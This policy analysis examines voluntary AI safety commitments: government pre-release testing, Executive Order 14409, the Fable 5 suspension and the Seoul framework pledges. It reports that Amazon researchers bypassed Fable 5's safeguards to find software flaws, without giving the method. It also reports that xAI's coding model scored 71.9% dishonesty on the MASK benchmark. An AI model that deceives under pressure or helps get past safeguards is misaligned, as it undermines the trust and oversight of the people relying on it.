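By 2025 some testing had become much deeper. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave both institutes internal documents, early versions of its safeguards, and models with no protections. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the renamed US institute.) One attack the testers developed led Anthropic to redesign the structure of its safeguards instead of patching a single weakness.

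OpenAI reported similar benefits in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led to product changes. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

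Both accounts come from companies with an interest in looking cooperative, but they describe specific flaws and fixes, so they are better evidence of changed conduct than a general statement of support. They also show that the work had moved away from a check before each release, toward testing that can improve a product without delaying it. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the product after its release, and OpenAI wrote that ongoing collaboration could be more valuable than one-off tests before deployment.

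### How many releases governments tested

No complete count exists for 2025 and 2026, because neither government publishes a list of the models it receives. In January 2026 a member of the UK Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The minister declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

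The institutes' published totals do not show how often testing came before release either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years, but some of that research took place after release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That figure includes evaluations of models that were still unreleased, but NIST does not say how many.

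Individual cases give a minimum. The table includes some releases from 2024 for comparison.

| Model or product | Released | Known government access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | None for the UK institute |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | UK institute tested it |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | US and UK institutes tested it jointly |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | US and UK institutes tested it jointly |
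| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | None for the UK institute |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | May and August 2025 | Both institutes tested safeguards |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | UK institute tested safeguards; CAISI had early access |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | UK institute tested safeguards |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | UK institute had access |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | US government and UK institute tested safeguards |

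In 2025 and the first half of 2026, at least six models or products went to a government before release, and at least one major model did not go to the UK institute. Companies and governments choose which tests to mention, so the list probably overrepresents the more cooperative companies. It includes nothing from Meta or xAI, which may have given no access or may have given access that nobody announced.

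Google DeepMind had earlier given access when its rivals did not, which makes Gemini 2.5 Pro the clearest lapse. The UK institute received the model only after release. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its safety pledges over the model (Nolan, 2025), although their complaint concerned missing safety information and rested on the later Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3. The criticism may have contributed, but one change in behavior is not enough to show that it did.

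### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then the administration was worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had held back because it was so good at finding weaknesses in critical computer systems. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026), that concern prompted a new executive order.

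President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) will use the benchmark to decide which models are covered.

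These 30 days come before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. An earlier draft provided for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could comply by giving access for much less time. The order is also narrower than the Bletchley statement, since a model qualifies only through its ability to hack, not through biological or social risks. Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

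The administration then decided to keep the framework secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release and that some technical details should stay classified. But she argues that a developer should be able to predict whether its model will face review, how long the review can last, and how to challenge the result. Export rules for encryption and computer hardware have long used public thresholds while officials kept their assessment methods secret. De Mooy also objects that about 100 organizations have received early access under unpublished criteria.

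There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since the Ada Lovelace Institute had warned that companies can train a model on the questions evaluators will ask. But this does not require hiding the categories of dangerous ability, the time limit or the number of reviews, which people outside government need to know to tell whether a company has kept its promise. Public checking also became harder days after the order, when the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to reports cited by De Mooy. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for external auditors, but the framework under the executive order has no public equivalent.

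### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but had strong safeguards added so that the public could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work.

Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Amazon warned the government, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs an export license for a particular product. The letter meant Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic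 could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic had let the US government and the UK institute test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the Amazon finding narrow and objected that other public models could find the same flaws. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but said that this order did not follow such a process.

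Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that Commerce's use of export law was unprecedented and that lawyers questioned whether the law covered the mere use of a model. Commerce's order still fit the wording of Trump's executive order, which ruled out only licensing based on its own section about frontier models. Ten days after the president had described early access as voluntary, his administration showed that it could stop a release by other means.

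On 26 June the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic maintained that much weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in the Amazon report.

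On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also promised the government earlier and wider access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. It said it would assign staff to help the evaluators, contribute computing power and quickly share information about serious jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the preceding weeks' work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Christopher Padilla, who had overseen export controls under President George W. Bush, called the administration's record an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

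### Why access grew

The Bletchley promise did little by itself. Most of the companies involved had not acted on it after six months, and Google DeepMind failed to follow it for a major model in 2025. Its main contribution was probably indirect, since Sunak launched the UK institute at the same summit and companies could not give the government access for testing until it had testers. Even this contribution is uncertain, because Britain already had a government task force on frontier AI that might have grown into a similar institute.

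The separate agreements have a better record. Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed first, account for most of the known tests. But Anthropic let the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet two months before signing with the US institute, so it may just have put an existing practice in writing. The threat of regulation may also have mattered, since California was considering a controversial AI safety bill when the companies signed in August 2024 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety*, 2024).

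The usefulness of the tests explains the companies' behavior in 2025 better than that threat does. Both companies gave testers deeper access than before, even though the Trump administration had rescinded Biden's executive order and the UK institute still could not block a release. The institutes offered expertise in security and weapons that the companies would struggle to hire, and they reported flaws privately. Both companies also wanted government contracts, so they had some reason to seek officials' goodwill. Testing was little burden to them as long as it did not delay a launch.

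State power became more important in 2026, when giving governments access began to involve real delays. Anthropic widened its promises as its newest product returned to the market after a suspension. That summer, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a two-week restricted rollout. De Mooy thinks companies were probably cooperating because resisting would hurt them more. The May agreements came before the Fable 5 order, but Anthropic was already discussing the government's new approach with officials by late April, so other companies may also have expected firmer demands.

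Comparing Britain with the United States might show whether companies share models because the tests are useful or because the government has power over them. Britain's institute does similar work but has no power to stop a release. If companies now share models earlier with the American government but not with the British one, American pressure is the more likely cause. If access grows equally in both countries, the usefulness of the tests would explain more of it. The comparison would require a list of which models each government received and when, and neither government publishes one.

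## The Seoul commitments: the duty to publish a safety framework

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by South Korea and Britain. This was the first large joint pledge with a deadline, which the White House and Bletchley promises lacked. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Outsiders can judge whether a company kept this promise because the framework has to be public.

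### What the companies promised

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It has three outcomes, divided into eight numbered undertakings.

| No. | Outcome | What each company undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Managing risk | Assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| II | Managing risk | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain them, and check whether a model has crossed them |
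| III | Managing risk | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds |
| IV | Managing risk | Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy it |
| V | Managing risk | Keep investing in the ability to do all of this |
| VI | Accountability | Adhere to I–V, and assign roles and resources for doing so |
| VII | Transparency | Report publicly on I–VI, unless this would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information |
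| VIII | Transparency | Explain how outsiders take part, if at all, in judging the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it |

The deadline is in the opening paragraph, where the companies agree to "demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework". That paragraph also repeats most of the White House commitments as current best practice. Companies may later change their approaches, but they must publicly explain why.

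The Seoul commitments go further than the White House commitments because they link test results to decisions. But each company chooses its own thresholds. It should get input from its home government "as appropriate", and the commitments specify only that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Another weak point is the definition of frontier AI, which covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose models lag behind could argue that little of the pledge applies to it. This is a poor excuse for publishing nothing, since the text names the companies, and several well behind the leaders published frameworks.

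### Who published, and when

The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added Nvidia, the coding company Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, as MLex (2025) reported.

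METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, keeps the main record of which signatories published frameworks, an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025 it listed 12 published frameworks and six signatories with none. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In December 2025 the index still listed the same six companies as having no framework.

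| Company | Signed | First framework | At the February 2025 deadline | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 | Met | Version 3.4 (2026) |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 | Met | Version 2 (2025) |
| Google | May 2024 | May 2024, days before Seoul | Met | Version 3.0 (2025) |
| Naver | May 2024 | June 2024 | Met | No update listed by December 2025 |
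| Magic | February 2025 | July 2024 | Met | No update listed by December 2025 |
| Amazon | May 2024 | February 2025 | Met | No update listed by December 2025 |
| Cohere | May 2024 | February 2025 | Met | No update listed by December 2025 |
| G42 | May 2024 | February 2025 | Met | No update listed by December 2025 |
| Meta | May 2024 | February 2025 | Met | Version 2, under a new name (2026) |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | February 2025 | Met | No update listed by December 2025 |
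| Nvidia | February 2025 | By March 2025 | Unclear | No update listed by December 2025 |
| xAI | May 2024 | August 2025 | Draft only | Full version in force |
| IBM | May 2024 | None for severe risks | Summary of existing practices | Same in December 2025 |
| Samsung | May 2024 | On-device AI only | Narrower document | Same in December 2025 |
| Inflection | May 2024 | None | Missed | None by December 2025 |
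| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None | Missed | None by December 2025 |
| Mistral | May 2024 | None | Missed | None by June 2026 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | May 2024 | None | Missed | None by June 2026 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None | Missed | None by December 2025 |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | None | Missed | None by December 2025 |

Ten of the 20 companies therefore had a finished framework by the deadline, and 12 had one by the end of August 2025. The June 2026 entries come from the Future of Life Institute, whose latest index covers only seven of the 20 signatories, along with two companies that did not sign.

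The number of companies that failed to publish a framework depends on how one treats IBM and Samsung. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of 20, including both. But a footnote in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes the two companies' documents as similar responses to the Seoul pledge. Counting those documents would raise the share of companies that eventually published from 60 to 70 percent. Inflection is also a somewhat unclear case, because Wang and colleagues cite a page on its website called "Our policy on frontier safety", but METR does not count it as a framework.

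### xAI's draft and final versions

xAI did bring a document to Paris, but it was an eight-page draft. According to *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, the draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development". It also failed to explain how xAI would choose and apply safeguards, which is the third undertaking in the Seoul text. xAI said it would release a revised version within three months. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that this second deadline, 10 May, had also passed.

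In July 2025 xAI released its flagship model Grok 4 without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). A system card describes a model's testing and risks, and other leading developers usually publish one with a new model.

xAI published its full framework in August, six months late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the company had removed specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4's results on hacking tests had already exceeded those thresholds. xAI may not have broken its own rules, since the draft excluded models already in development. But it dropped the thresholds after releasing a model that exceeded them, so the question of what xAI should have done could not arise under the final version.

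The final version still contains some numbers. For the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI's condition for release is a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on a benchmark called MASK. AI Lab Watch also argues that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

Either public criticism or European Union rules may have pushed xAI to finish the framework, since the timing fits both. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and xAI has signed the safety chapter of the EU code of practice, which requires a framework.

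### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a document that committed it to very little. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. One criterion is whether a framework states the maximum risk the company will accept, which for biological risks could be a number of deaths.

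Each framework received a score between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, making 780 scores in all. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then checked every score for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. G42 scored 24 percent, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Amazon and Microsoft 18 each, Nvidia and xAI 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18 percent.

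Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a high standard, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could make much stronger commitments without waiting for new science. The gap between the median score and what companies could achieve by copying the best existing practices is largest in governance, at 20 percent versus 75. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic describes in any detail an executive responsible for risk.

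Risk analysis is the weakest of the four areas, judged by what the best frameworks achieve. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most use terms such as "meaningful uplift" for the help a model might give an attacker, without stating how much help is meaningful. None gives a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. There are almost no commitments to look for previously unknown kinds of risk. The median score for safeguards against loss of control is 6 percent.

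Even where companies give figures, the figures differ greatly. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Seoul text allows both because it lets each company define intolerable risk. Cohere declined to cover radiological and nuclear risks or self-replication because it considered research on them still immature.

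There are reasons to be careful with the ranking. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, was also the lead author of the paper that the criteria come from. The researchers looked only at the frameworks, so their results can differ sharply from broader assessments. They put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

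A company can also score low without breaking its promise, because the Seoul text does not require a risk officer or an internal audit. It does require thresholds, and METR found no capability thresholds in three of the 12 frameworks, those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. But the text allows other kinds of threshold, such as estimates of risk, so the missing capability thresholds suggest weak compliance without proving a breach.

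Nine days after the Paris summit opened, the Midas Project (2025) tried to judge compliance with the whole pledge. It concluded that ten of the original 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component. Meta was one of the ten, even though it had published a framework on time. No company received a grade above B-, and six received an F.

Publishing a framework is also much easier to verify than following it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had promised to pay for outside reviews of their compliance. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which relies partly on a survey of the companies themselves, listed Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented. It listed OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as still in progress, two years after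 both companies promised at Seoul to adhere to their undertakings.

### How much the pledge changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes these documents as the inspiration for the pledge. The duty to publish therefore required nothing new of the three companies, although Google may have timed its framework to the summit. Magic had also published its framework about seven months before it signed.

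The other 16 companies had no framework on METR's list when they signed. Eight of them later published one: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. If the pledge led all eight to publish, it changed the conduct of half of the 16.

The publication dates are the best evidence that the Seoul deadline had some effect. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published their frameworks in February 2025, in the days before the summit or as it opened, and xAI released its draft at the same time. No law required a framework that month, and so many companies would be unlikely to finish at once by coincidence.

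It is harder to tell whether these companies would have published later anyway. The EU was already drafting its code of practice, so large developers could expect to need a framework before long. Some had already written similar documents. Wang and colleagues cite an overview of safety policies that Meta prepared for the Bletchley summit in 2023. For Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the pledge may have done little more than bring publication forward by some months. It could have mattered more for smaller developers such as Cohere and Naver, which had less reason to expect a law to require the same document soon.

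But companies that wrote their first frameworks after the pledge produced weaker ones than those that had started earlier. Stelling and colleagues gave the three companies with frameworks before Seoul an average score of 29 percent, and the other nine an average of 16 percent. Part of the difference may come from practice, since all three early companies had revised their frameworks by the time of the study. Even so, Naver and Cohere both published on time but scored 10 percent or less.

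Among Chinese developers, signing the pledge made no visible difference to whether a company published a framework. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of them published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign and have not published one either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) suggests that self-governance is a less prominent norm in Chinese business and that companies there rely on existing state regulation instead. This may explain why the three signatories published no framework, though it does not explain why they promised to.

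Companies may fail to keep a promise even when keeping it is easy. A framework can be short, and METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers that are not yet at the frontier. IBM and Samsung have ample resources to write one. The companies that did not publish a framework seem to have lacked a reason to bother. By contrast, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum met the deadline. They build the most closely watched models, exchange safety practices with each other, and were the most likely targets of a future law. Any or all of these factors could explain their compliance.

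### The response to the missed deadline

Under the Seoul text, nobody is responsible for collecting the frameworks, and there is no consequence for failing to produce one. Neither the British nor the South Korean government appears to have publicly challenged a company for missing the deadline. The last recorded change to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was the addition of the four new signatories on 7 February 2025. Two of those four gained a place on an official list of responsible developers but published no framework.

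Governments were also losing interest in AI safety by the time of the Paris summit, the deadline for publishing the frameworks. Wilhelm (2025), in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, observes that speakers there emphasized the benefits of AI over its risks, which left the future of the pledge in doubt.

Watchdogs and journalists responded to the breaches. METR's public list made each missing framework easy to spot, and the Midas Project graded the companies and drew attention to xAI's second missed deadline. Because the commitment was precisely worded and easy to verify, there was little room to dispute the breaches, unlike after Bletchley, when people disagreed about whether the companies had promised anything at all. But the breaches had no serious consequences for the companies, and after ten months of exposure, none of the six without a framework had published one.

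Mistral is the clearest example, because it has continued to develop larger models. On 6 October 2026 it introduced Large 4, its most capable model so far, and said it would release the weights publicly by the end of the month. It called the model state-of-the-art among open models for work that includes cybersecurity, one of the main risk areas in other companies' frameworks. Mistral may have an unpublished framework. It has signed the EU code, under which companies give their frameworks to regulators but need to publish only a summary, and only if this helps to assess or reduce risk.

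Approaching laws seem to have influenced companies that already had frameworks more than the Seoul deadline did. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller versions as American and European compliance dates drew near. METR's newer index, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from 2026. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, although the Seoul text obliges them to explain such changes.

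### Similar pledges in the G7 and China

Two other voluntary schemes address many of the same issues. The G7 countries issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of their Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, started a reporting scheme for the code. Companies answer a questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Because every company answers the same questions, the answers are easier to compare than the Seoul frameworks, which each company organizes in its own way.

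But fewer of the leading developers have taken part. Of the six G7-based companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted substantive reports, while Meta, Mistral and xAI submitted none. The three that reported are the same three that had safety frameworks before Seoul. A new voluntary scheme may therefore attract mainly the companies that already disclose the most, and reveal little about the rest.

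Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, which had not signed at Seoul, made their own AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. METR's March 2025 index cites an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, of how these mirror the Seoul text, and Wilhelm likewise sees them as a sign of growing agreement on standards. Agreement on principles has not yet led to similar disclosure. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu, and it attributed their ratings on frameworks largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own policies.

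The next summit after Paris, held in India in February 2026, does not seem to have renewed the duty to publish. In its index, which includes evidence up to June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still assesses companies against the 2024 text and tracks no later summit pledge on frameworks. Companies that missed the original deadline have therefore never had a new one under the pledge.

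## The Seoul commitments: the promise to halt

In the fourth commitment of the Seoul text, which AGORA archives, each signatory promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the company's thresholds. The promise makes no exception for what competitors do. Of the pledges companies made in 2023 and 2024, this one comes closest to the choice in the two-company example, because keeping it could mean giving up a valuable release.

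The promise is weaker than it sounds because each company controls when it applies. The company chooses the threshold and judges whether a model has reached it and whether the safeguards are good enough. Signatories agreed to give examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk, but nobody else has to approve their decisions.

Two companies can therefore keep the promise while doing opposite things. Suppose company A sets its threshold at a model that could help a science graduate make a known biological weapon, and company B sets its threshold at a model that could help an expert team make something far worse than COVID-19. If a new model falls between the two levels and nobody can make it safe, A has to stop and B can release it. At Seoul, the companies agreed to have safety frameworks but not on their content, and a promise to hold back can reassure a rival only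 if both companies mean the same thing by it.

A company may also move its threshold later if it publishes its reasons. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, describes one example, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped both that threshold and the promise to make an affirmative case. It kept only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

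### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Most thresholds are too vague for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed them. xAI had a numerical one, a 50 percent limit on dishonesty, which its framework of 20 August 2025 included among the thresholds the company "may utilize" to manage risk (xAI, 2025). Dishonesty is measured with MASK, a test that puts a model under pressure to lie and checks whether its answer matches what it otherwise appears to believe.

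About a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a model built for programming. It had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the model works through a program that lets it search directories, edit files and run code.

xAI published the score and gave two reasons for going ahead, which AI Lab Watch quotes from the model card. The first was that Grok Code Fast 1 had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, so its overall risk was low. The second was that xAI did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so the MASK results did "not currently pose serious concerns". AI Lab Watch notes that the company never directly acknowledged exceeding its own limit.

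The second reason is hard to accept. xAI had adopted the limit to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, and a model that edits files and runs code has more opportunity to act outside human control than one that only answers questions. Gallagher makes the same objection in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that draws on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies.

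It is less clear whether xAI also broke the Seoul pledge. The pledge covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and xAI considered this model weaker than its own Grok 4 in the relevant respects. xAI overrode a rule in its own framework, but the pledge may not have required it to apply that rule to this model. Even so, the episode is evidence against the idea that precise wording makes a promise hold. xAI chose the numerical limit itself, set it leniently and measured the result, and the limit still did not delay the launch.

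A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just within the limit, according to Gallagher. The limit may have given xAI a target to work toward. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), by April 2026 the company was measuring dishonesty with a modified version of MASK and penalizing harmful tendencies during training. Modifying a test can be reasonable, but it means the company controls both the test and the limit. The Future of Life Institute concluded in mid-2026 that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

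### The Gemini 3 Deep Think update

A company can also avoid reaching a threshold by not testing a new model against it. Incomplete evidence suggests that Google did this. On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

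Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run "additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

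A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this model, so users had seven days' access to an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The timing supports her inference but does not prove it. Some of the jump in the puzzle score may also have come from the extra reasoning time rather than a stronger underlying model.

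If Google ran the additional evaluations before the launch, it kept its Seoul promise to assess risks before release and at most failed to be transparent. If it relied only on the old tests, it probably broke that promise. Nothing in the account suggests that the model crossed a danger threshold, so the promise to halt was never triggered. The seven-day gap also shows how little a company might gain by skipping a step, since Google was about to publish a model card anyway.

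### Clauses that depend on competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would increase the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards could do less good.

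OpenAI said it would make a change only after confirming that the risk had shifted, judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledging the change publicly. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

Other companies had already done something similar. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version, adopted five months after Seoul, let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was on track to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections, as Williams and Freund recount. In February 2025 Google DeepMind made some of its own measures depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

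The Seoul text made the promise to halt unconditional, but within eleven months of signing, all three companies whose frameworks had inspired the pledge had conditions about rivals in their own documents.

A competitor clause can help sustain an agreement through the threat of a response to any breach, but OpenAI's clause works better as a way out for OpenAI than as a threat to anyone else. A rival that dropped its safeguards would suffer little if OpenAI then relaxed some of its own while remaining the more careful of the two.

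Such clauses also make each company's restraint depend on its least careful capable competitor, even if that competitor never signed at Seoul. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute objected that under this approach "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". If several companies have such clauses, one release by a careless developer could loosen all their requirements at once.

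### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic had made the plainest promise to halt. According to Williams and Freund, its Responsible Scaling Policy barred the company from training or releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. As models became more capable, the company would have to move to a higher level or pause.

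Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain its current ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It had planned to require itself, at higher capability levels, to protect model weights against state-backed attackers, but this is now only one of the industry recommendations. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

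Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same kind of argument. It would then delay until it matched their level of protection. It makes no promise to delay when several companies are close together and some of them are careless, which is the situation most like the present.

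Anthropic replaced the old commitment with two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals the company will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, the company assesses the dangers of its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify those dangers. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

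#### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument in the policy is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one careful company paused while the rest continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

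In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also says that risk was hard to measure. It had expected models to cross thresholds visibly, which would have helped it persuade governments and other companies to act. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower studies did not show that it was high. The company also says that it could have written easy requirements for the higher safety levels and met them, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

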